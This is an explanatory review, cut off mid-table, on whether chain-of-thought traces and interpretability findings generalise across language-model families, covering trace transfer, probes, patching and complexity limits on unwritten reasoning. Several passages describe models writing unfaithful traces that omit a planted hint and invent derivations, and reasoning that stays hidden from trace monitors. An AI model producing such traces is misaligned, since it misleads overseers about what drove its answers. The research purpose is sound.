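# Do explanations of chain-of-thought reasoning generalise between language model families?

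## What is being explained, and three ways an explanation can generalise

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Many such models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call the text of those steps a chain of thought, or a trace for short. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method of putting eight worked problems before a new one in the prompt. One of them was about a man with 5 tennis balls who buys 2 cans of 3. Its worked answer gave the 6 new balls first and then the total of 11, while the usual prompt gave only the total. The largest models then wrote their own steps and solved more than twice as many problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, as they did with the usual prompt, but smaller models did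 not improve. Developers now train models to write such steps without any examples in the prompt.

A chain-of-thought trace is in plain language, so it looks like an explanation of how the model reached its answer. Other explanations come from inside the network. Either kind starts with one model and may not hold for a model that another developer trained on different data. Saying that an explanation "generalises" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

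### How a model writes a trace

A model given the sum 17 × 6 + 5 first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer rewrites the vector at every position, using the vectors at earlier positions. These vectors, one for each layer and token, are the model's activations. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

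Suppose the resulting trace is "17 × 6 = 102, 102 + 5 = 107". Once 102 is written, it is input to every later pass. This matters because a standard model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row for each token. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of this research by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes the written tokens as external memory. The network can do the addition without working out the product again.

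Besides the text, later positions draw on the activations at earlier ones, including anything the network worked out there but never wrote down. The model may have worked out 102, or even 107, before either number appeared in the trace, and nobody can tell by reading it.

Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots in place of the steps in one test, and write the steps after the answer in another. In both tests, the models did about as well as they did with no steps, so the benefit in those models came from meaningful steps written before the answer. These tests don't show whether each step describes how the network got its result. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour, but added that a full account of the computation behind an answer was still missing.

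### Families, architectures and training

A model family is one developer's line of models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, with shared training data, tokenizer and design. An architecture is the way a network computes, and different families often have the same one. All three of these consist mainly of standard transformers, the design sketched above. A result that holds in both Llama and Gemma therefore generalises across families, but it hardly tests whether the result generalises across architectures. Looped transformers would be a harder test. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, studied one called Ouro, which runs the same layers up to four times for each token. State-space models differ even more from standard transformers, because they keep a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back over every earlier position.

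Model family can matter even for a small sum. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modular Arithmetic* that Llama 3 has a single token for a number such as 347, while Gemma 2 splits it into digits. Llama 3 therefore writes 102 in one pass and Gemma 2 needs three, so anyone who looks for "102" in the activations is looking for slightly different things in the two models.

Models from different families can also share a training method. Developers train reasoning models to write long traces before answering. One of the two main kinds learns by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, with rewards for correct answers and the right format and no human-written traces, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*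 (2024). Its traces were hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the successor model was first trained on thousands of conversational examples, then trained further with consistent language as one of the aims. Because developers can train for readability, a trace's readability is by itself weak evidence of how the network computes.

Distilled models learn to copy another model's traces. DeepSeek had R1 write solutions to a large set of problems, kept the correct ones and trained smaller Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models on them, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. Distilled models copy more than format. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ReJump* that they take over their teachers' reasoning behaviours, and *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) reports that they produce steps like the teacher's on problems outside the training set.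 If a Qwen model and a Llama model distilled from the same teacher produce similar traces, the obvious reason is the shared teacher, even though the models belong to different families.

### One sum, three claims

**Trace transfer** is the claim that a trace from one model leads other models to the same answer. We can test it on the sum by deleting the final 107, giving "17 × 6 = 102" to a second model and letting it finish. The second model receives only the text and computes its own activations. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) ran this kind of test in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* and measured what they call consistency. If l(x|z) is the answer that model l gives to question x with trace z in place of its own, consistency is how often l₁(x|z) matches l₂(x|z) across questions and pairs of models. The score needs a baseline with an empty trace, because two competent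 models will both get 107 without help. At least three of the five models in the main comparison are Qwen-based, so some of the agreement is within a family.

**Transfer of a faithfulness finding** is a claim about traces in general. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. Suppose the model is given the same sum again, with the line "My teacher got 117" added to the prompt. It now writes "17 × 6 = 112, 112 + 5 = 117" and does not mention the teacher. The added line changed the answer, but the trace omits it. Pan and colleagues list several studies that found models inventing derivations to fit a planted answer. The rate of such omissions might generalise. If one model leaves out these hints most of the time, models of other families may do so too, even if their traces are worded completely differently.

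The claim of **a shared mechanism** is that something found inside one network also exists in others. Testing it here means looking for 102 in both models' activations and checking whether each model uses it to reach 107.

An explanation may generalise in any combination of these three ways. A second model may follow the trace to 107 even though the first never relied on it. Two families may leave out hints equally often for different internal reasons. Two models with the same mechanism for multiplication may differ in how readily they mention the teacher, since that depends on other parts of their training.

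### Correct, convincing, consistent, faithful

The trace containing 112 also shows why correctness, faithfulness, consistency and plausibility must be distinguished. It is incorrect, and it is unfaithful because it omits the hint. It may well be consistent, since another model given "17 × 6 = 112" may also answer 117, and Pal and colleagues count agreement on a wrong answer as agreement. It is also plausible to a reader who does not check the multiplication. A trace that read "the teacher got 117, so I will go with that" would be just as incorrect but much more faithful.

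Correctness applies to both the steps and the answer, and the two usually go together. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that ended in the right answer and found that 48 had sound steps and two reached the answer by luck.

Human ratings measure plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement should have no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness on a small sample, so the two may still be related, but this does not justify inferring one from the other in a single case.

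Jacovi and Goldberg also note that many evaluations rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They do not endorse this assumption. If it were true, matching answers would be enough to show a shared mechanism, and the three claims would be much harder to tell apart. They also want faithfulness judged by degree, for a particular model and task, so a score from one model does not automatically apply to the next.

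### Looking for 102 in the activations

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's activations. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) trained a separate linear probe for each layer and token position on 10,000 arithmetic problems, then tested it on 2,000 others that shared no expressions with the training set. If a probe predicts 102 well before the model writes it, the activations already contain that information in some form. A probe can also be trained to predict the correct result of a step rather than the written one. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports probes that recover the correct result 80 to 90% of the time in the best layers. In the run with the teacher's hint, a probe that still predicted 102 while the trace had 112 would be a sign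 that the text did not match the model's computation.

Merin shows that probes can easily mislead, whether they fail or succeed. In four models, a digit copied from the question was demonstrably present at the last token of the prompt, yet a standard probe read it with an accuracy of only 0.12 to 0.27, where chance is 0.10. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent. A successful probe is also ambiguous, because the activations at one position encoded the two operands in a way that let a probe read even random functions of them almost perfectly. A probe might therefore find 102 in a network that never multiplied 17 by 6, just because both operands are present.

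Activation patching comes closer to showing what the model uses. The researcher replaces some activations in one run with those from another and checks whether the output changes. In an example from Baeumel and colleagues, the model is working on 347 + 231 = 578. Replacing the activations of its units-digit neurons with those from a run on 261 + 512 = 773 should change the answer to 573. Such swaps changed only the units digit in 51% of addition problems in Llama 3 8B. For the running example, one could patch in activations from 17 × 7 + 5 and see whether the answer changes from 107 to 124. Even if it does, the swap may have carried over the 7 rather than the product 119. In a two-step arithmetic task, Merin's swaps changed the answer in 28 to 35% of pairs when they also carried over a copied digit, but in 1 to 3% after Merin removed that digit's directions.

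A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. They often compute it by taking the average activations on texts that show the behaviour, such as checking an earlier result, and subtracting the average on texts that do not. If the model checks its work more often when the direction is added, the direction affects checking, but it may also affect other things.

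A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. People, or another model, label each feature based on the texts that activate it most. A label might be "result of a multiplication", but it is a guess from examples. Comparing two models requires a dictionary that covers both.

The closest thing to a search for 102 is a study of a single model. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2-3B prompts such as "2 + 3 * 3 =" and converted the activations at each layer directly into next-token predictions. The intermediate value (9 in this example) appeared among these predictions for 2,799 (63.6%) of 4,401 sums that the model got right without writing any steps. Many of Llama's computations therefore probably pass through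 such a value. The study doesn't show how the model got the other third right, or what the same test would find in Gemma or Qwen.

### What "the same mechanism" can mean

Suppose that someone does look inside both models. Whether they share a mechanism still depends on how much has to match.

| Level | What has to match | In 17 × 6 + 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Outputs, or habits visible in the trace | Both write 107; both go back to check 102 |
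| Algorithm | The abstract steps | Both multiply, then add |
| Features | The quantities that the activations encode | Both hold 102 before the addition |
| Circuit | The components and how they connect | Corresponding neurons and attention heads pass 102 on |

Models can behave alike in the answers they give but differ in the steps they write to reach them. Zeng and colleagues compared three models on a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 11, 11 and 12. All three found the same solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it directly, Grok 3 Mini Beta did the same and then verified the result, and DeepSeek-R1 tried several paths and backtracked.

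The same answer can also come from different algorithms. Baeumel and colleagues cite earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that found two pathways for arithmetic, one for the rough size of the result and one for its last digit. A model that treated the running example this way could combine "a bit over 100" with "ends in 7" without ever representing 102, even though its trace might contain 102.

One algorithm can in turn have several circuits. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by n. Earlier researchers had found two circuits for this task, both of which place the numbers on a circle. The "clock" circuit adds their angles, and the "pizza" circuit averages the two points. McCracken and colleagues showed that both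 carry out one abstract procedure, in which groups of neurons each narrow the answer to a set of candidates and the network picks the candidate that best fits them all. They compare this to writing the same search program with either a linked list or a queue. Whether clock and pizza count as the same therefore depends on whether one compares algorithms or circuits.

Full-sized language models give less reason to expect a match across families. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) used a task in which the model has to work out who received a drink from whom. The study made variants of each model by altering parts that play no role in the task, then tested whether a model's activations resembled those of its own variants more than those of another model. A score of 1 means the comparison cannot distinguish the two models. The average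 score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Both families can do the task, but they appear to do it differently, although this evidence covers only one simple task and two older families.

When comparing features, one has to decide whether they must have the same direction to count as the same. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) compared sums in text with sums in images within Gemma 4 12B. When the directions that controlled the answer for text were reused between text and images on the same operation, they recovered 53.2% of the effect on average, and 91.4% after a rotation and rescaling. Similarity scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) ignore rotation, so they cannot distinguish shared directions from a shared arrangement in different directions. The contrast between model families was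 larger. Number codes that repeat at regular intervals accounted for 84% of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B and 23% in Gemma 4 12B.

A circuit component's location in one model is a poor guide to its location in another, even when the models are closely related. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, each trained on the same data from nine random seeds. The heads appeared at around the same point in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied considerably more than their timing. A claim that some head does a certain job would therefore still hold in a retrained copy of the same model, but a claim that names the head and layer may not.

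## What theory says about written reasoning and shared mechanisms

A conclusion that follows from the architecture alone would generalise much better than one about the location of a particular attention head, because it would hold for every Qwen, Llama and Gemma model built as a standard transformer, whatever its training data. Theorists have one such argument about reasoning traces, which is that a standard transformer cannot do certain long calculations without writing intermediate tokens. They have no comparable argument that two models doing the same task do it in the same way.

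### Why a long calculation needs a trace

In a standard transformer, information can only move up through the layers, and only the written token goes back to the bottom. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude that any sufficiently long series of steps must pass through the written reasoning at some point.

Suppose a model is given a list of n rearrangements to apply in order to five cups, and has to say where every cup ends up. A model that writes down the arrangement after each step needs only one small update per token, while one that must answer at once has to do all the work within its fixed number of layers. A longer list gives the model more positions to compute in parallel but does not add layers.

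*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument quantitative. It defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can reach on it. Any fixed number of passes through a transformer, including a single pass, is such a circuit. So if someone replaces a finished trace with filler, or with anything else that ignores the trace's contents, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. A fixed-depth computation also cannot write the trace, even roughly. If a model scores 90% on a task with a ceiling of 50%, the distribution of its traces must differ from that of any fixed-depth imitation by at least 0.4, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This holds for every transformer, however it was trained.

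They tested the theorems on a version of the cup task with 60 possible arrangements, known as the word problem of the group A₅. Small transformers that had learned to write every intermediate arrangement scored 100%, even with 128 shuffles. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced the trace, they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%, where guessing gives 1.7%. Qwen3 models then attempted the same problem in words. Qwen3-32B reached 62% on four shuffles with its trace, and no Qwen3 model got above 3% without one. But the Qwen3 models did just as badly without a trace on two easier versions of the task, which a fixed-depth circuit can solve perfectly, so the theoretical limit on such circuits probably wasn't what held them back.

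### How much each length of trace adds

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of tokens in its trace, relative to the input length n. It compares the transformer with standard classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits with counting gates can solve, while NC¹ allows circuit depth to grow with log n. L contains the problems a program can solve with memory proportional to log n, and NL is the same except that the program may also guess. P contains the problems a program can solve in polynomial time.

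| Trace tokens | What the model can solve | Conjecture involved |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰, which includes majority votes | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, for the cups to be out of reach |
| About log n | At most L | L ≠ NL, for finding a route through a one-way road network to be out of reach |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can, including the cups | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, for this to be a gain |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, which includes systems of linear equations | TC⁰ ≠ P, for this to be a gain |

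The third row relies on a construction much like the cup example. Each trace token records the machine's current state, and the next pass uses attention to fetch the next input symbol and then looks up the new state. Such constructions need an idealised form of attention and a slightly non-standard normalisation step. The upper limits in the table don't need these assumptions, so they apply more safely to real models. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that a transformer can't learn what it can't express, but that training may not find a construction even when one exists.

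The bound in the second row has since been tightened. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model with a fixed vocabulary stays inside TC⁰ if it writes only about log n tokens. Its argument is that the number of possible traces is then polynomial in n, so a fixed-depth circuit can check them all in parallel.

AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory during 2026, but the conjectures in the table appear to be still open. In October, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) still listed TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ as a conjecture, and the study of scaffolds still had to assume that NL does not fit inside TC⁰. The ceiling for the cups task from He and colleagues also depends on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, since that task is as hard as any in NC¹. According to *TC0 wires*, an entry in a list of open problems,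 a sharper version of a known bound on circuit wiring would be enough to prove that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

The year's major results do not affect these conjectures. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, which is not one of the assumptions used here. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof that L = RL = BPL, which means that random choices do not let a program with logarithmic memory solve more problems. The proof does not cover NL, which is defined by guessing rather than by random choice. Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP separates two algebraic analogues of P and NP, but Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) cautions that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

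A side claim by Merrill and Sabharwal has even gained support. They argued that a trace of about n tokens cannot handle every context-free language, the kind of nested syntax found in programming languages, unless parsing takes only about n² steps. The best general parsers are as fast as matrix multiplication. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) covers OpenAI's proof that 2.25 is the optimal exponent for matrix multiplication by arithmetic circuits, so improving those circuits will not bring parsing down to n².

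*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves, without relying on a conjecture, that raising the permitted trace length from r(n) to r(n)^(1+ε) always lets transformers solve new problems, for any ε above 0 and any reasonable r(n) of at least n. For example, transformers can solve some problems with n^1.01 tokens that they cannot solve with n. The proof starts from the Time Hierarchy Theorem, which says that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Together with known simulations between transformers and ordinary computers, this theorem already implied that transformers can solve more problems with t⁹ tokens than with t. The paper then shows, by padding inputs with blank symbols, that if one small increase in length added nothing, the next would add nothing either. Repeating this step would eventually imply that t⁹ tokens add nothing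 over t, which is a contradiction. Some problems therefore need a long trace whether or not TC⁰ equals NC¹, but the proof does not show that a familiar problem, such as the cups, is one of them.

### What the argument leaves open

A model can still do short calculations without writing them down. The sum 17 × 6 + 5, for example, is far too short to need a trace. When He and colleagues replaced four open models' traces with filler, the models still got 13 to 33% right on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems.

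It is also hard to tell from outside which tasks are short enough for a model to do without a trace. When He and colleagues trained small transformers to do the cup task this way, models with two layers could follow about 8 shuffles, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. That is well over one shuffle per layer, presumably because a layer can merge several neighbouring shuffles. The number of steps in a human solution is therefore a poor guide to how many of them a model has to write.

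The argument also doesn't establish what the words in a trace mean. A model could use the names of 60 fruits for the 60 arrangements of the cups, and every theorem above would still hold. Korbak and colleagues accept this, but they expect traces to be readable because models learn from huge amounts of human text before they learn to reason, and so tend to use written steps roughly as people do. They also warn that a trace can contain some of the reasoning needed for a hard task while other relevant reasoning stays hidden.

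The architecture of standard transformers forces a sufficiently long calculation to leave something in the trace, whatever the model family. Whether a person can read the trace depends on training, which differs between developers, so readability may not generalise between families. The same applies to what Korbak and colleagues call the propensity to think out loud, meaning that models often write steps they do not need.

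A shared architecture is a rough guide even to what models can do. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what a transformer can do in a single pass with the performance of small transformers and large language models. No theory fitted the results, though predictions that a task would be hard were more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. Fixed-depth circuits with counting gates can compute parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones), but small transformers could not even fit their training data on it, so the obstacle there seems to be training. Pretrained language models also behaved differently from small transformers trained from scratch. Altabaa and colleagues infer that a theory of language models has to account for data and training as well as architecture.

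### Looped transformers can skip most of the writing

Looped transformers such as Ouro can fit more computation between one token and the next. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) construct one in which a single written token stands for L steps of computation, where L is the number of loops. With L = 4, a 12-step calculation looks like this:

| Written token | State it records | States that never appear |
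|---|---|---|
| First | After step 4 | After steps 1, 2 and 3 |
| Second | After step 8 | After steps 5, 6 and 7 |
| Third | After step 12 | After steps 9, 10 and 11 |

The visible part gets shorter, and a reader sees only three of the 12 states. The block still runs 12 times, and the total amount of stored activations does not shrink.

Memory is the difficult part of the construction. In an ordinary transformer, every layer can use every earlier token, but in this looped design, the second loop at one token can read only what the second loop stored at earlier tokens. Zhou and Lu therefore arrange the simulated computer's memory as queues whose lengths fit the number of loops. In their example, with L = 3 and a queue of seven symbols, step 11 needs the symbol from step 5, which the model can reach because it is exactly two tokens back in the same loop.

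How far this weakens the serial argument depends on L, the number of loops. If L is fixed, as in Ouro with its maximum of four, the network is in effect a deeper transformer, and the ceiling from He and colleagues still applies when it writes no trace. It can do a longer calculation between two written tokens, but the length is still bounded. The unwritten calculation can grow without limit only if L grows with the problem.

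The construction proves what is possible, without experiments. Its tokens are the internal states of a simulated machine rather than sentences, and it assumes the input is already in the model's memory in the right form. Zhou and Lu conjecture that with large L, such computation may be hard to learn by pretraining alone. Next-token prediction training corrects only the written states, so the skipped ones get no direct supervision.

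He and colleagues found a result that fits the conjecture, though their models were not looped. They trained four-layer transformers to write only every k-th arrangement of the cups. For every k above 1, the models did no better than guessing, although four-layer models that wrote no trace could follow about 30 shuffles when they were given the correct arrangement at every position during training.

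### Does a task determine its mechanism?

Two models that both write down every arrangement of the cups may still work out each update differently. Checking this would require a reliable account of the mechanism in each model, and even a single network may have several such accounts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this problem, known as non-identifiability, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed causal tests of whether they matched the network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network's activations.

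The function "exactly one of a and b is true" shows how this can happen. A network can compute it as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and may have units that fit either description. This complicates comparisons between families. If one team reports the first algorithm in Llama and another reports the second in Gemma, both models might pass the tests for both. If the two teams report the same algorithm, that may be because they tested for the same one. The networks in the study were tiny, and it is unclear how much better or worse the problem is in a language model. Méloux and colleagues mention one possible remedy, which is to require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

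In *Not All Solutions Are Created Equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that two-layer linear networks can produce the same outputs from different hidden representations, and different outputs from the same representations. These networks compute y = W₂W₁x, where W₁x is the hidden representation of the input x. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ changes the representation to GW₁x but leaves the output unchanged. Suppose two inputs have the hidden activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 and dividing the weights applied to it by 10 changes the activations to (10, 1) and (10, −1), which point in almost the same direction (a cosine of 0.98), without changing any output. Two networks can also share W₁ but differ in W₂, which gives them identical representations and different outputs.

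So neither kind of similarity implies the other. Braun and colleagues also found that accuracy on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not remove this freedom, but robustness to noise in the weights removes much of it. If real models have similar representations, something beyond getting the same answers must have caused this.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that the representations of neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities (such as text and images) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They offer three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find a good representation that others also find, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. They also derive the representation that models would converge on in an idealised world with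 one type of training. In that representation, the similarity of two observations would reflect how much more often they occur together than chance would predict.

The hypothesis is that representations converge as models grow and learn more tasks, not that today's models already match. Huh and colleagues also allow that text and images may each carry information the other lacks, and that specialised systems may not converge. Most importantly, "representation" here means the pattern of similarities between inputs, so the hypothesis doesn't require matching neurons, circuits or algorithms. Two models could represent "17 × 6 + 5" as similar to the same other inputs and still compute 107 in different ways.

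## Giving one model's written reasoning to another model

Giving one model's reasoning trace to a second model tests whether the words have a meaning that both models can use. For example, a model that used the names of fruits for arrangements of cups could still reason in writing, but no other model could follow it. The evidence comes from open models because most developers of proprietary models release only summaries of their traces, as Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) note in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*.

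### One trace, five readers

Pal and colleagues had five reasoning models read one another's traces. The models were Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, OpenThinker-7B, GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, where the number in each name is the size in billions of parameters. Each model worked on 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench and 100 from Instruction Induction. MedCalc-Bench problems give a patient's notes and ask about a clinical value, and only an exact match counts as correct. Instruction Induction problems give five pairs of inputs and outputs and ask for the rule that connects them, such as finding the word with the most vowels and counting its consonants. These answers are scored by how similar their wording is to a reference answer.

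Each model answered with four kinds of reasoning trace: an empty one, its own, another model's in place of its own, and an "ensemble" trace that several models had written together. A separate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, first deleted every sentence that stated the answer and left the rest word for word, so that a model given the trace could not do well just by copying the last line.

The consistency score measures only how often the models' answers match, averaged over pairs of models. Suppose five models read the same trace for 17 × 6 + 5, and three answer 107, one answers 117 and one answers 102. Three of the ten pairs match, so consistency is 30%. If all five answered 117, consistency would be 100% even though the answer is wrong.

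On MedCalc-Bench, consistency between the models' answers rose from a baseline of 25% to 66% when the models were given the same trace. On Instruction Induction, it rose from 54% to 62%. The MedCalc-Bench increase is striking because when a single model generated one trace by always taking the most likely token and another by sampling, its two answers matched only about 20 to 50% of the time. Much of the variation in answers therefore seems to come from the trace rather than the model reading it. Some of it also depends on the model, since agreement was higher in pairs that included the model that generated the trace.

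Much of this agreement is on wrong answers. Two models can agree on the right answer only if both are right, so the rate of correct agreement cannot exceed their average accuracy, which no shared trace raised above about 42%. At least 24 of the 66 percentage points of agreement must therefore be shared errors. A few of these may be mistakes in the benchmark, but the trends stayed the same when Pal and colleagues repeated the analysis with corrected answers.

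Accuracy on MedCalc-Bench, with stated answers removed, depended heavily on who had written the trace:

| Trace supplied | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS 20B | QwQ 32B | DAPO 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Own | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| From Nemotron | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| From GPT-OSS | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
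| From QwQ | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Best ensemble | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

A weak model's trace can substantially lower another model's score. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.45 with no trace, 0.43 with its own and 0.24 with Nemotron's. Another model's trace can also help, as when Nemotron's score rose from 0.14 with its own trace to 0.34 with QwQ's. With only 100 problems, differences of a few hundredths mean little, but each of these changes amounts to about 20 problems.

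Nemotron, the weakest receiver, also benefited from stated answers, which accounted for part of its gain from complete traces. It scored 0.39 on GPT-OSS's traces when they still contained the answer and 0.26 when they did not. OpenThinker-7B did about equally well either way (0.40 with the answer and 0.44 without).

### Traces that models write together, and traces after more training

To build an ensemble trace, two "generator" models each propose three candidate sentences of at most 15 tokens. A third model, the evaluator, picks the candidate with the lowest perplexity, which is the one it would have been most likely to write itself. That sentence joins the trace, and the process repeats until a generator ends the trace or the trace reaches a maximum length.

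This procedure tends to discard sentences that only the model that produced them would generate, which is probably why ensembles gave some of the highest consistency scores. On MedCalc-Bench, the ensembles with GPT-OSS as the evaluator did best. But ensembles hardly improved accuracy. The best one averaged 0.40 across the five receivers, while GPT-OSS's traces alone averaged 0.39.

Reinforcement learning can also raise consistency without raising accuracy. Pal and colleagues trained two further models on MedCalc-Bench and passed their traces to the same five receivers. Training the first, a 1.5B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, raised consistency among the receivers from 0.11 to 0.39, but their accuracy stayed flat (0.30 before and 0.29 after). By the same argument as before, at least 10 of those 39 points are shared errors. Training the second, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, raised both consistency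 (from 0.25 to 0.46) and the receivers' accuracy (from 0.25 to 0.44). With two models and one benchmark, it is hard to say which outcome is typical.

### Four of the five models are probably Qwen models

OpenThinker-7B is probably a Qwen derivative, like QwQ, Nemotron and DAPO. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, list its successors, the OpenThinker3 models, as versions of Qwen2.5 trained on QwQ-32B's traces.

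If the four models other than GPT-OSS-20B all count as Qwen models, six of the ten possible pairs are within one family, and the other four all include GPT-OSS-20B. An average over all ten pairs therefore cannot show that traces transfer between families as well as they do within one. GPT-OSS-20B's traces raised OpenThinker-7B's accuracy from 0.18 to 0.44, which is some evidence of transfer between families, but this evidence depends on a single model from outside the Qwen family.

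### Copying the answer or continuing the reasoning

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a better mix of families. They gave reasoning traces from two Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B to two smaller Qwen3 models, SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Eight of the twelve pairs combine models from different families.

When given complete traces on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the receivers came within 0.2 percentage points of the provider's accuracy on average, although the smallest could solve only 16% of the problems alone. Because these traces still contained their answers, Cheng and colleagues tested what the receivers were using by cutting each trace into ten segments and supplying the first segment, then the first two, and so on. The receiver had to answer immediately in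 one mode and could continue the reasoning first in the other.

On AIME, receivers that had to answer immediately mostly copied the answer from the trace. Of their first correct answers, 94.5% came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer, and the four receivers improved almost together despite widely different abilities. When receivers could continue the reasoning, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer, so copying cannot explain most of those successes.

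Some of that 88.1% probably had little to do with the trace, because the receivers could solve between 16 and 46% of the problems alone. Cheng and colleagues looked separately at 494 cases in which the receiver failed without a trace but succeeded with a prefix of the trace that did not yet contain the answer. A language model sorted these prefixes by what they contributed. In 235 cases the prefix mainly set up an approach, in 234 it contained intermediate results, and the other 25 were mixed or unclear. In one problem, about a game in which players remove one or four tokens at a time, GPT-OSS's prefix did little more than explain how to work out losing positions from smaller ones, and this was enough for the Llama receiver. The sorting was rough, since the researchers agreed with only 42 of the 50 labels they checked.

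The other two benchmarks show that the results depend heavily on the task. On MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions draw heavily on factual knowledge, 64.4% of the first correct immediate answers came before the trace stated the answer. The receivers already differed in accuracy without a trace, and their ranking stayed roughly the same for much of the trace's length, so their answers probably relied on knowledge they already had.

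ZebraLogic consists of puzzles about which person lives in which house and what each of them owns. A receiver could often give the full solution before the trace did. When a receiver first answered correctly, the trace had stated an average of 83% of the solution if the receiver answered without further reasoning, and 38% if it reasoned further.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether agreement among receivers could replace knowledge of the right answer. When they stopped each AIME trace as soon as all four receivers gave the same immediate answer, accuracy was 12 points below the provider's. When they waited for the receivers to agree on the same answer for two segments in a row, accuracy was 1.5 points above the provider's. The trace had already stated the answer by the stopping point in 92% of cases under the stricter rule and 67% under the looser one. Early agreement between models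 is therefore weak evidence that they have understood a trace correctly.

### The task, the sender and the receiver

Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, paired four sender models with seven receivers on four benchmarks. They measured three things that a single accuracy score would mix together:

| | Measure | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | Varies most with |
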